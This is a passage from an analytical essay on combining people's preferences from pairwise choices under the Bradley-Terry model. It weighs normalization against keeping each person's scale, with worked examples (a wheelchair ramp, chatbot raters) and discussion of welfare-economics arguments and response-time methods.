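For example, suppose each person compares every pair of ten options twice, giving 90 answers, and v is 0.1, about the variance of ten options spaced evenly from 0 to 1. The error variance is then 0.18. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of √ρ for range normalization, which is the person's true fitted range divided by the range we expect to estimate.

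| Consistency β | Signal variance β²v | Reliability ρ | √ρ | Signal left by range normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.00625 | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

If we added the estimates without normalizing, the first person would have four times the influence of the second and 16 times that of the third. Variance normalization reduces these ratios to 1.6 and about 5, and range normalization has a similar effect. The range is no less sensitive to error, because the highest estimate tends to have a large positive error and the lowest a large negative one. The second person's true fitted range is 1, but their estimated range averages about 1.7.

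How much normalization helps depends on how erratic people are. When e² is much larger than β²v, √ρ is nearly proportional to β, so two very erratic people keep almost the same relative weights as before. For example, √ρ is 0.093 for someone with β = 0.125 and 1.97 times as large for someone with β = 0.25. With the raw estimates, the ratio would be 2.

These are differences in average influence, so adding more people does not remove them. Suppose that in a large population, everyone with β = 4 wants the exact opposite of what everyone with β = 1 wants. Without normalization, the more erratic group, with β = 1, must make up over 80 per cent of the population to get its way. Variance normalization lowers this threshold to 61 per cent. If the erratic group has β = 0.25 instead, the threshold is 94 per cent without normalization and 84 per cent with it.

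More answers would make the estimates more reliable. Reliability depends on β and n only through β²n, so a person must answer about 1/β² times as many questions as someone with β = 1 to reach the same reliability. The third person in the table would have to answer 1,440 questions instead of 90 to match the second person's reliability.

### How far the formula can be trusted

Setting every slope to 1/4 overstates how informative the most consistent person's answers are, because those answers are often predictable. If the ten options are evenly spaced, using the correct slopes raises the error variance at β = 4 from 0.18 to about 0.33 and lowers √ρ to 0.91. The comparison with β = 1 hardly changes.

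Another problem is that the utilities have no finite estimates if an option never loses. Wu and colleagues restate Ford's condition that finite estimates exist only if, however we divide the options into two groups, each group contains an option that has beaten one in the other. With β = 4 and two comparisons per pair, there is about a 10 per cent chance that the person's best option wins every comparison or their worst loses every one. The analyst must then penalize large utilities to get finite estimates.

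The error also depends on which pairs people compare. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, bound the error in the estimated utility gap between two options using their "effective resistance", which treats comparisons as wires connecting the options. In the example, the gap between any two options has an error variance of 0.4. If the person instead used all 90 answers to compare each option with its immediate neighbours, the variances would add up like resistances in series, reaching 3.6 for the gap between the first and last options.

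A better fitting method is unlikely to help much. Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021) prove in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model* that maximum likelihood, the standard method, achieves the smallest possible total squared error when there are many options. To do better, the analyst needs more answers or extra assumptions about what people want.

### A vote cast by chance

If someone chooses at random, the utilities that fit their choice probabilities are all zero, but the utilities estimated from 90 choices will not be, because some options will win more often than others by chance. With ten options and two comparisons per pair, the errors in the estimates behave like draws from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.45. Ten such draws typically span 3.1 standard deviations, so the random chooser's estimates have a range of about 1.4.

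Range normalization rescales the random chooser's estimated range to 1, as it does everyone else's. Before normalization, that range was about a third of the range of someone with β = 4. Afterwards, the two are equal, so the random chooser's noise is counted on the same scale as the other person's preferences. There is no visible sign of this problem with 90 answers, whereas with unlimited data the random chooser's range would be zero and normalization would require dividing by zero.

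Random votes do the most harm in small groups. In a panel of five, one could easily decide a close result. In a large group, independent errors partly cancel. After variance normalization, 100 random choosers typically move an option's total by about as much as ten accurately measured people who agree about it. This cancellation makes the result less random, but the random choosers' votes still add no support, on average, for the options they want.

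### Correcting for reliability

An analyst who knows the error variance e² can divide the estimates by the standard deviation of the signal alone, √(variance of the estimates − e²). This is the same as dividing the normalized utilities by √ρ. Each person's preferences then have full weight on average, whatever their β.

The correction enlarges the errors as well as the signal. A corrected utility has a signal variance of 1 and an error variance of (1 − ρ)/ρ, which in the example is 0.11 for β = 4, 1.8 for β = 1 and 28.8 for β = 0.25. The most erratic person's errors then have a standard deviation of 5.4, so on many options they would outweigh the preferences of several people whose preferences the analyst can estimate accurately.

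Estimating the correction from one person's answers is also difficult. For someone with β = 0.25, the estimates have an expected variance of 0.186, of which 0.18 is error. The observed variance will be below 0.18 just over half the time, and subtracting the error then gives a negative number, which has no real square root. The same happens about a fifth of the time for someone with β = 1.

The correction works better for groups. Suppose an analyst combines the preferences of adults and children, and estimates the children's average reliability from repeated questions. Dividing the children's average normalized utilities by their average √ρ would restore their influence as a group, and their individual errors would largely cancel. This would take many children, because an average over 288 people with β = 0.25 is only as precise as an average over 18 people with β = 1.

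### Averaging over what the analyst does not know

A Bayesian analyst would normalize each utility function the person might have and then average them, weighting each function by its probability, rather than normalize a single estimate. She should do this if she wants to choose the option with the highest expected total of normalized utility.

Normalizing each possible utility function and then averaging them brings back the unequal weights. Each function has a variance of 1 after normalization, but the functions disagree about which options are good, so their average has a smaller variance. If the analyst knows nothing about the person's preferences in advance and treats each normalized utility as a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, her best guess is ρ times the corrected estimate. The person's signal then has a weight of ρ, less than the √ρ it had under ordinary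 variance normalization.

| Method | Influence of β = 4 relative to β = 1 | Influence of β = 4 relative to β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the estimates without normalizing | 4.0 | 16 |
| Variance normalization | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Variance normalization, corrected for reliability | 1 | 1 |
| Averaging normalized utilities over uncertainty | 2.5 | 27 |

The most erratic person would have had more influence, relative to the first, if the analyst had never normalized, because ρ is nearly proportional to β² when reliability is low, whereas the raw estimates are proportional to β. The analyst gives everyone's preferences equal importance, but she has little idea what some of them are, and a best guess based on so little information cannot favour any option strongly. Anyone who thinks people are owed an equal effect on the result, and not just equal concern, will find this unsatisfactory.

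Much depends on what the analyst assumes about people she knows little about. In the calculation above, she starts from indifference between the options. She could instead start from what other people want, as Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, does with ratings of chatbot answers from the PRISM dataset. Raj fits a straight line for each rater, which converts a shared reward model's score for an answer into the rating that person would give. The method then pulls each line towards the average rater's. The person's own estimate gets a weight of

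τ² / (τ² + V),

where τ² is the variance between raters and V is the error variance of that estimate. This has the same form as ρ, so raters with little data end up close to the average.

The method predicts ratings better. The typical error on a 100-point scale was 25.5 points with one line for everybody, 23.7 with a separate line for each rater, and 23.3 when Raj pulled the lines towards the average. But predicting ratings is a different aim from giving people an equal say. A rater the model has little data on can count as much as anyone else, but mostly in favour of what the shared model rates highly. The adjustment also left the accuracy of predicted choices between two answers at 68.34 per cent, because changing a person's scale does not change which answer they are predicted to prefer.

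An analyst worried that children would lose influence could pull each child's utilities towards those of the average child instead of the average person. If she pulled them all by the same proportion, the children's average would stay the same, so the group would keep its influence even though she knew little about any one child. She would have to choose the groups in advance, and the method wouldn't help a child whose wishes differ from other children's.

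### How few choices people supply

Most datasets contain far fewer than ninety answers per person about the same ten options. A January 2024 dataset from the chatbot comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, fewer than three each (Aiyer and Shao, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, had 821 usable judgements from 87 participants, or about nine each. Answers in such datasets are also spread over many questions. Whitfill and Slocum observe in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) that datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses, so the analyst can't tell how often a person would make the same choice again.

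*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* measured consistency directly, which is rare. Ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers, and preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. In the ten-option example, someone with a β of about 3.5 would agree with themselves this often, while someone with β = 1 would do so only 53 per cent of the time. If these ten people are typical, most raters are nearer the consistent end of the earlier table. But with nine answers instead of 90, the error variance would be at least ten times as large, and even a rater with β = 3.5 would have a √ρ of no more than about 0.64. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* dealt with the inconsistency by testing its models only on pairs where participants had called one response "much better".

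Sometimes a dataset has enough answers from each person, but the sampling method separates them. *MultiPref*, a dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, has 227 annotators and four annotations for each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025), which estimates how strong people's preferences are, warns that randomly sampling comparisons could leave only one from some annotators. It therefore samples annotators rather than comparisons, keeping each person's answers together.

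An analyst can manage with fewer answers by assuming that people's preferences have something in common. In *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe each person's utility as a weighted sum of a few features learned from everybody's choices, so only the weights have to be estimated for each person. This reduces random error but introduces bias if someone cares about a feature that the shared set leaves out. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* cites work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which ten comparisons were enough to estimate a new user's weights.

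Shared features reduce the information problem but don't remove it. With K uncorrelated features of equal variance and T answers, the error variances of a person's weights add up to about 4K/T, again using the slope at zero. For example, suppose there are two features and ten answers, and two people care equally but one picks their preferred option 67 per cent of the time and the other 55 per cent. Their fitted utilities differ in size by a factor of 4. After normalization, their values of √ρ are 0.75 and 0.27, so the more consistent person still has 2.8 times as much influence. The features could also add to the inequality, since a feature that matters mainly to erratic choosers is harder to detect.

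### Averages without normalization

People's average utility can be estimated accurately even when each person answers only a few questions, but the methods for doing so don't weight people equally. Aiyer and Shao study a setting in which many users each compare one pair of options d times. The aim is to rank the options by average utility, and Δ is the smallest difference in average utility between any two of them.

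Averaging the usual estimates across users works badly. If an option wins W of a user's d comparisons, the usual estimate of the utility gap is the logarithm of W/(d − W), divided by β. If the analyst knows that gaps cannot exceed 1 and cuts off any estimate above that, errors can only lower the estimate for someone whose true gap is 1. This bias is of order 1/√d and does not average out over users, so the number of repetitions needed grows as 1/Δ². Aiyer and Shao replace the logarithm with H(W) − H(d − W), where H(k) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H(0) = 0. With three wins out of three, for instance, the replacement equals 1.83, while the logarithm is infinite. The bias then shrinks exponentially as d increases, so the required number of repetitions grows only as the logarithm of 1/Δ. Aiyer and Shao prove that no method can improve on this rate.

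This result assumes that everyone has the same known β. If people differ, the same calculation recovers the average of their fitted utilities, which weights each person in proportion to their β. In a simple sum, the errors average out to nearly zero, so they don't change anyone's expected influence. They do change it under normalization, because the analyst divides by a spread that the errors have inflated. The analyst also couldn't normalize properly in this setting, because each user compares only one pair, and normalizing over two options amounts to a majority vote.

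Any form of normalization also requires a record of which answers came from the same person, because each person's range or variance must be calculated from their own answers. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that a small amount of labelling, pairing each answer with another from the same user, makes it possible to partly correct direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model.

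Suppose users with similar preferences are grouped into types, and every type has judged every comparison. Shirali and colleagues give a training objective that leads to the right language model without a separate reward model for each type, but it learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no such objective can use the rest. To use all the data, the analyst has to fit a reward model for each type, which normalization also requires.

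### People who never make mistakes

Everything above assumes that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, the analyst infers the difference in utility between two options from how often the person picks the worse one, so someone who never errs reveals only a ranking. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) shows that as β grows without limit, the analyst can no longer use a person's answers to distinguish between utility functions that rank the options in the same way.

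A choice gives the most information about the size of the gap between two options' utilities when the person picks the better option about 92 per cent of the time. Barnett and colleagues use this in a simulated system that chooses which of 21 people to ask, knowing each person's β. It starts with the most consistent people, who quickly establish the order of the utilities, and later asks more erratic people to learn the sizes of the gaps. *Active teacher selection for reward learning* (2023) gives an example in which a system must recommend one of two conferences, and the right choice depends on how much more relevant one kind of paper is than another. In this example, asking a less consistent professor is sometimes more useful than asking a more consistent one.

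Both systems assume that everyone has the same utility function, so they can use one person's mistakes to estimate how strongly someone else prefers one option to another. When people want different things, only Ada's own mistakes can show how strongly she prefers A.

If Ada's choices are perfectly consistent, the penalty that keeps her estimated utilities finite also determines the distances between them, placing the options at nearly equal intervals in order of rank. If Ben became perfectly consistent, his estimated utilities for A, C and B would be 0, 0.5 and 1 after range normalization, although his true utility for C is 0.6. The estimates would be the same if his true utility for C were 0.01 or 0.99. If everyone chose perfectly, adding up these evenly spaced scores would amount to a Borda count, which ignores the strength of preference that relative utilitarianism is supposed to take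 into account.

Whitfill and Slocum make a related point about choices that are almost certain. Nearly everyone would pick an answer without an obvious spelling mistake over the same answer with one, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both improvements as equally large because people choose them equally often.

### Noise that does not fit the model

Some people make mistakes that don't depend on how close the options are. Suppose a person presses the wrong button in 10 per cent of comparisons, whatever the options. Their choice frequencies again depend only on the order of the options, so their normalized utilities will be evenly spaced, or nearly so. Normalization then removes the error rate, but it also removes every sign of how strongly the person feels. For Ben's three options, C would again be 0.5.

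A more realistic chooser might follow the Bradley–Terry model most of the time and occasionally stop paying attention. Someone who answers at random in 10 per cent of comparisons picks any option at most 95 per cent of the time, which compresses large utility gaps more than small ones. A true gap of 4 appears as 2.65 and a true gap of 1 as 0.89, so the larger gap appears to be about three times the smaller instead of four. Rescaling multiplies both gaps by the same number, so it can't restore the original ratio.

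Noise that differs between options can do more harm, because it can put the options in the wrong order. Suppose a rater compares three chatbot answers, X, Y and Z, whose true utilities for her are 1, 0.6 and 0. X is long and she tends to skim it, so her impression of its quality varies with a standard deviation of 3, compared with 0.5 for the other two. If the variation is normally distributed, she will pick X over Y 55 per cent of the time, X over Z 63 per cent, and Y over Z 80 per cent. If she compares each pair equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit puts Y first. After range normalization, Y scores 1, X scores 0.90 and Z scores 0, even though X is her favourite and she usually picks it over Y. Collecting more comparisons would not correct the order and would make the analyst more confident in it.

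With enough data, an analyst could detect this. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of X over Z must equal the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z. In the example, the two comparisons with Y imply that she should pick X over Z 83 per cent of the time, but she does so 63 per cent of the time. The check requires many answers to the same three questions, which few datasets contain.

Research on wrong models of choice has mostly concerned how well an analyst can serve one person. Ghosal and colleagues simulated people giving feedback in simple grid-based navigation tasks, and compared estimating β with fixing it at 1. When people were much more erratic than β = 1, the fixed value led to considerably worse decisions. Assuming too little consistency did much less harm. Their explanation is that an analyst who overestimates β treats mistakes as strong evidence, so the calculated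 likelihood of the person's true goals falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Scaling up a random chooser's estimated utilities to give them a full vote resembles this error, because it treats chance results as firm preferences.

Ghosal and colleagues also found that estimating β helped when the simulated people had systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, that no value of β describes correctly. A low β made the system rely less on feedback it was misinterpreting. This helps when the system serves one person, but when it adds up many people's preferences, discounting someone's unreliable answers also gives everyone else more influence over the result.

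## Is the scale that normalization removes noise or strength of preference?

Even with perfect estimates, normalization is a remedy only if the differences in scale it removes come from noise, and choices alone cannot show whether they do. Ada's fitted utilities in the first example were 4, 0 and 0 for options A, B and C, and the table gives two descriptions of her that both produce these numbers. The worked examples in this section were calculated for this reference unless a source is given.

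| | Careful Ada | Keen Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency β | 4 | 1 |
| True utilities of A, B and C | 1, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Picks A over B | 98.2% | 98.2% |
| Fitted utilities | 4, 0, 0 | 4, 0, 0 |
| Range-normalized utilities | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| True totals for A and B, with Ben and Cy | 1 and 2 | 4 and 2 |
| Option with the highest true total | B | A |

Normalization picks the right option if Ada is careful, and adding the fitted utilities picks the right one if she is keen. We could not tell whether she is careful or keen by observing more of her choices.

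### Scale and taste in choice modelling

Economists who model the choices of shoppers and travellers have long known about this problem. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere showed how to compare two sets of choices that may differ in noise. The analyst fits the same coefficients to both sets, plus a number for the ratio of their scales, and tests whether separate coefficients would fit much better. If one group's coefficients for price and speed are 2 and 1, and another's are 4 and 2, a scale ratio of 2 explains the whole difference. But the analyst can't tell from this test whether the second group chooses more carefully or cares twice as much about both price and speed.

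Researchers later tried to separate the two by letting scale vary from person to person alongside tastes. Stephane Hess and John Rose argued in 2012 that this cannot work. A person's scale multiplies all their coefficients, so a model with varying scale is another way of writing a model in which the coefficients vary together. Models with varying scale often fit the data better, but Hess and Rose attributed this to the models' more flexible distributions of tastes.

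The problem is worse if the analyst doesn't know what form the noise takes. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, point out that the analyst then can't infer anything certain about preferences from choices. Suppose x appeals to a person more than y by 1 unit on 60 per cent of occasions, and y appeals more by 3 units on the other 40 per cent. The person usually picks x, but y is more appealing by 0.6 units on average, so y has the higher utility. The Bradley–Terry model rules this out by assuming that the noise is symmetric.

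The choice between adding fitted utilities and normalizing them therefore depends on whether consistency or strength of preference varies more between people. Suppose the two vary independently and the logarithm of each is normally distributed. Let λ be the share of the variance in the logarithm of people's fitted scales that comes from strength. The expected strength of a person's preferences is then proportional to their fitted scale raised to the power λ. Adding fitted utilities amounts to assuming that λ = 1, and normalizing them amounts to assuming that λ = 0. If λ = 1/2, Ada's weight is the square root of 4, so A and B tie at 2. Her favourite should win only if strength accounts for more than half of the variance.

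But consistency and strength of preference may be related, because people tend to take more care over decisions that matter to them. If β rose in proportion to how much a person cared, the fitted scale would be proportional to the square of their strength of preference, and its square root would again be the right weight. Normalization would then discard evidence of strength, while adding the fitted utilities without normalizing them would exaggerate differences in strength.

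### The cost of erasing strength

Suppose three people share the entrance to a block of flats. One uses a wheelchair and needs a ramp, which is worth 10 units of utility to her. Her two neighbours think a ramp would be ugly, and each would be 1 unit better off without it.

| | For the ramp | Against the ramp | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| True utilities | 10 | 2 | Ramp |
| Fitted utilities, everyone has β = 1 | 10 | 2 | Ramp |
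| Fitted utilities, wheelchair user has β = 0.1 | 1 | 2 | No ramp |
| Normalized utilities, any positive β | 1 | 2 | No ramp |

Normalization gives each person one unit of weight on the only decision they face, so the neighbours win by 2 to 1. Noise doesn't cause this error, which would remain if everyone chose perfectly. The third row shows that keeping the scale doesn't reliably protect people with a lot at stake either. If the wheelchair user also chooses very erratically, perhaps because of a brain injury, she loses under both methods.

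Normalizing over a wider set of options would help her. If she and her neighbours also had other decisions to make, and everyone's utilities over the whole set had a range of 20, the ramp would count for 0.5 in her normalized utilities and 0.05 in each neighbour's, so she would win by 0.5 to 0.1. But this depends on the neighbours caring about something else in the set roughly as much as she cares about getting through the door.

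Cases like this are the main reason for keeping the scale. *The Sign Estimator* also favors keeping it, and calls the pooled fit's discounting of confident users undesirable. Its model assumes that every user's choices have the same amount of random noise, so any difference in scale between users must be a difference in how much they care. But the paper hints at another possibility when it describes users whose choices hardly vary as those who "care most strongly (or have the most informed opinion)". Being better informed is a reason for extra weight on questions of fact, but it doesn't make a person's wishes more important, so it doesn't justify extra weight in a sum of preferences the way caring more does.

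Defenders of normalization can reply that keeping the scale lets people gain influence by claiming extreme stakes. If the residents state their own utilities, each neighbour can claim that the ramp would lower his utility by 6 units, and together they outweigh the wheelchair user's 10. If the analyst infers utilities from choices, the neighbours can get a similar result by rejecting the ramp whenever they are asked. Normalization over these two options prevents both tactics, because each neighbour's preference counts for one unit however he answers. However, it also limits the wheelchair user's honest claim to one unit. Protection against exaggeration matters more when people know how their answers will affect the result and have a reason to distort them, which is more likely in a residents' meeting than among paid annotators.

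### Counting in just noticeable differences

The tradition that began with Edgeworth's just noticeable differences holds that the fitted scale is right, even when it reflects how finely a person perceives differences. Edgeworth called the equality of these units between people "a first principle incapable of proof" (quoted in Ng, 2024, *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*). In 1952, Leo Goodman and Harry Markowitz adopted a similar principle. They assumed that each person can distinguish only a limited number of levels of satisfaction, and that moving up one level has the same ethical importance for everyone.

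Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, explain why such a unit could be measured from choices. Someone who takes sugar in coffee can't taste the difference between n grains and n + 1, for any n, but can certainly taste the difference between none and a spoonful. We can represent this by saying that person i prefers x to y only if

uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(y) > δᵢ,

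where δᵢ is the person's threshold. Multiplying uᵢ and δᵢ by the same number changes nothing, so only uᵢ/δᵢ, the utility measured in thresholds, has any meaning. In the Bradley–Terry model this is the fitted utility again, apart from a constant. On this view there is nothing to disentangle, because the product of β and utility is what society should add up.

The case for adding it up rests on an axiom called Consistency. Society also has a threshold, δ₀, and if two allocations differ only in what person i receives, society prefers one of them exactly when i does. Now raise i's utility by exactly δᵢ. Any larger rise would be noticeable to i, and therefore to society, and any smaller rise would be noticeable to neither. Society's utility must therefore have gone up by exactly δ₀. Since this is true of every person and every starting point, society's utility is

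u₀ = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + (δ₀/δ₂)u₂ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ

for allocations that differ by whole numbers of thresholds. People with smaller thresholds get larger weights, and the addition itself follows from the axiom.

Ng derives the same rule from an axiom about majorities that he first published in 1975. Under this axiom, society should prefer x to y if at least half of the people noticeably prefer x and nobody noticeably prefers y. If social welfare changes smoothly, it therefore stays the same when half the people gain the largest amount they can't notice and the other half lose the same amount. The table applies two such changes to four people, counting that amount as one unit.

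| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Combined effect | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Welfare is the same after both changes, so two units for person 1 must be worth the same as two units for person 4. The same argument works for any pair of people.

The two derivations have different weaknesses. Argenziano and Gilboa object that Ng's axiom would let society take one cent from someone who won't notice and give it to someone who will, which they think involves a feeling of deception. Ng answers that their own sum of utilities would also approve the transfer. The sum would, but their society is indifferent to net gains smaller than a threshold δ₀. Ng's complaint about their axiom, Consistency, matters more for adding up preferences between shared options. Consistency compares allocations that differ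 only in one person's goods, and it assumes that people care only about their own goods. A ramp or a chatbot's answer is the same for everyone, so no such comparison can be made. Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead, but he accepts that purchase data would then not be enough to measure the units.

The rule fits some common moral judgements. Argenziano and Gilboa observe that a disabled driver is likely to notice every extra 100 metres from a parking space, while other drivers might not, so a space near the door produces more noticeable differences for the disabled driver. Someone who is starving would also notice an extra dollar a day, which someone who spends 500 dollars a day would not. The rule would also favour the ramp, by 10 to 2, if the three residents were equally reliable choosers.

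In their next example it gives a worse answer. Two people share a good bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur can detect many differences between the wines and the other person can't, so the connoisseur gets the good bottle, though he may have acquired his palate only because he was rich enough to drink well. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that taste can develop. In a model with two periods, it may be worth giving the novice some good wine now, since he will then notice more later. But someone who starts with no sensitivity and can't acquire any never receives good wine in this model. That may be acceptable for wine, which such a person doesn't enjoy, but it is a bad precedent for people who notice few differences because of a lasting impairment.

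In the parking and wine examples, people notice more because the difference affects them more, but erratic choosers may miss differences that affect them greatly. If a new medicine made the wheelchair user so inattentive that her β fell from 1 to 0.1, her threshold would grow tenfold and the ramp's benefit to her would count as one noticeable difference instead of ten, even though she still couldn't get into the building without it. Thresholds inferred from choices therefore depend on both sensitivity and attention, and Edgeworth's principle is plausible only for sensitivity. Even for sensitivity, Fleurbaey and Zuber call the comparability of people's perceptions "far from obvious" and list Kenneth Arrow, Lars-Gunnar Svensson and Peter Hammond among the critics of the approach.

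Edgeworth accepted unequal weights. *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism* (2025) describes how he drew on evolutionary biology and psychophysics, the measurement of sensation, to model people as mathematical functions that included their capacity for pleasure. Because this capacity differs between people, he argued that utilitarianism does not always require equality. Anyone who favours adding up preferences because doing so treats people as equals therefore has a reason to look for another unit.

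### Equal influence whatever a person's skill

The opposite view is that influence should not depend on how well someone chooses, so society should equalize people's scales even if this loses information about strength. Elections already do this, since the vote of someone who could have gone either way counts the same as the vote of someone who never had a doubt. A person can hold this view without believing that all differences in scale are noise, because it is about how much say people should have, as is the defence of equal ranges on grounds of fairness.

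Elections also give a voter who needs a ramp the same weight as neighbours with less at stake. Most democracies address this through accessibility laws that a majority of neighbours can't override, rather than by making disabled people's votes count for more. Equal weights are easier to accept where such rights protect the people with the most at stake than where the sum of preferences alone decides what happens to them.

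People disagree about keeping the scale partly because they disagree about whether it is worse to lose influence for erratic choosers, which happens if the scale is kept, or for people with unusually strong needs, which happens if it is removed. Some people choose erratically and also have unusually strong needs. For them, an analyst needs evidence of how strong their preferences are that doesn't depend on how reliably they choose.

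### Checking answers before counting them

Normalization and its alternatives assume that an erratic person has a stable preference despite their noisy ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues found large differences between the same person's ratings of similar prompts, and they doubt this assumption. Someone who rates a greeting 10 and later 100 may have had no opinion about it. If so, rescaling their ratings gives full weight to something that isn't a preference, and an analyst should find out more before counting it.

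A person's answers can also be unstable because a question has more than one good answer. Chua and colleagues use the example of when Malaysia became independent. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia was formed with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore in 1963, so either date can be acceptable. Their study concerns disagreement between people, but one person could also prefer different dates on different days, depending on which event came to mind. Participants also wrote a short reason for each judgement, which can help an analyst distinguish a switch between two defensible readings from a careless click.

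Consistency doesn't guarantee that answers reflect preferences. In *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) show that averaging ratings on a five-point scale can reverse a perfectly reliable rater's preference. Suppose she rounds her utilities up to the next whole number. Every text from system X is worth 2.0 to her and scores 2. Half the texts from system Y are worth 2.1 and score 3, and the other half are worth 1.1 and score 2. X is worth more to her on average (2.0 against 1.6), but Y has the higher average score (2.5 against 2).

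The form of the question made a large difference in their experiment on stories written by versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They expected annotators to prefer larger versions to smaller ones, and to prefer human writing to the smallest version but not detectably to the largest. Ordinary ratings confirmed two of these five expectations, while asking annotators to estimate how likely they were to prefer one system's stories to another's confirmed all five. The expectations came from earlier research rather than from the annotators, so this is indirect evidence that the second method captured what annotators wanted.

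Checking answers for consistency is dangerous if the analyst drops everyone who fails. A child who contradicts herself may still want one of the options badly, and deleting her answers removes her influence entirely, which is worse than the problem normalization was supposed to solve. Asking her again in simpler words, or when she is less tired, takes more work but doesn't assume that she has no preference.

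### What response times can separate

People usually decide faster when one option appeals to them much more than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use this to recover preferences without assuming any particular distribution of noise. They infer a preference for x over y if, for every time limit, the person chose x within that limit at least as often as y. If a larger momentary gap always produces a faster decision, meeting this condition means that gaps above any given size favour x at least as often as y. The average gap must then favour x too. In the earlier example with gaps of +1 and −3, the fastest choices would all be for y, so the condition would fail and the analyst would know not to trust the 60 per cent majority for x.

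This establishes the direction of one person's preference. Comparing its strength with somebody else's is harder, as a standard model from psychology shows. In the drift-diffusion model, evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a threshold for one option or the other. If d is the average speed at which evidence builds up, h the height of the threshold and s the size of the noise, the log-odds of picking the preferred option and the average decision time are

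ln(P / (1 − P)) = 2dh/s² and T = (h/d) tanh(dh/s²).

Suppose d is proportional to the utility gap between the options. The table compares Ben with three versions of Ada.

| | Speed d | Threshold h | Noise s | Log-odds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Ada cares four times as much | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.48 |
| Ada waits for more evidence | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 7.71 |
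| Ada has less noise and a lower threshold | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 0.48 |

Response times would clearly identify an Ada who is consistent because she deliberates for longer. They can't distinguish the Ada who cares more from the one in the last row, whose preferences are as weak as Ben's but whose thinking is less noisy. Multiplying d, h and s by the same number changes neither choices nor response times, so the identification problem remains even when the data include response times. To conclude that Ada cares more, the analyst must assume that she and Ben have the same amount of noise.

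Surveys raise a similar difficulty. *Happy Times* (Liu and Netzer, 2023) uses response times to test the assumptions researchers make when they compare groups' average happiness using answers on a short scale. Its online experiment rejected some of these assumptions but broadly supported the usual models. *Who Likes It More?* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses response times to infer groups' preferences in surveys and to measure biases in their answers. Analysts could use these methods to find where ordinary survey results are unreliable. But the methods don't establish that equally fast answers reflect equally strong feelings in an adult and a child, or in a native speaker and someone reading a second language. When people judge chatbot answers, they also spend much of the recorded time reading.

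### What repeated questions can separate

Asking the same question twice under the same conditions does little to help separate noise from strength of preference. If a person picks a over b with probability P, they give the same answer both times with probability P² + (1 − P)². This depends only on P, and so only on the product of β and the utility gap. Both versions of Ada in the first table would repeat their choice between A and B about 96 per cent of the time. Someone who is indifferent and someone who is not paying attention would each repeat their choice half the time.

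Repetition is more informative if the conditions change and the preference doesn't. Suppose Ben's fitted utilities double when he answers in the morning instead of late at night. His preferences presumably haven't doubled in strength, so his β must have doubled. The ratio of his morning β to his night β is Swait and Louviere's ratio of scales, applied to one person. An analyst could use it to remove the effect of tiredness without changing the rest of his scale. If Ada's fitted range was still twice Ben's when both were rested, the choices would not show whether the remaining difference was skill or strength of preference.

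A calibration exercise like the one Ghosal and colleagues used can help with that remainder, because the analyst sets the stakes. But the wheelchair user might answer a practice question carelessly and a question about the ramp very carefully.

### Money and other shared yardsticks

If the options come with prices, an analyst can measure strength of preference in money without first measuring β. Let g be a person's utility gain from an option, μ the utility of one euro to them, and c the price. The probability of accepting is

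σ(β(g − μc)).

The analyst estimates βg and βμ, then divides the first by the second to get g/μ, the most the person would pay. The division cancels β, as normalization does, but the amount can still differ between people who care more and people who care less.

For example, suppose a euro is worth 0.01 units of utility to everyone in the block of flats. The wheelchair user would pay up to 1,000 euros for the ramp, and her two neighbours would pay 100 each to avoid it, so the ramp wins. But if she is poor and a euro is worth 0.06 units to her, she would pay only about 167 euros, less than the neighbours' combined 200, and the ramp would lose. Measuring preferences in money therefore removes the bias against erratic people but introduces one against poor people.

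An analyst could correct for this by giving more weight to a poor person's euro, if she knew how much more it was worth. *Judging Social Priority and the Marginal Utility of Income Among Individuals* (Hammitt, 2026) finds no objective method for comparing well-being between people. Each way of estimating how the value of money varies with income needs strong assumptions, so Hammitt concludes that the weights must be a matter of judgement.

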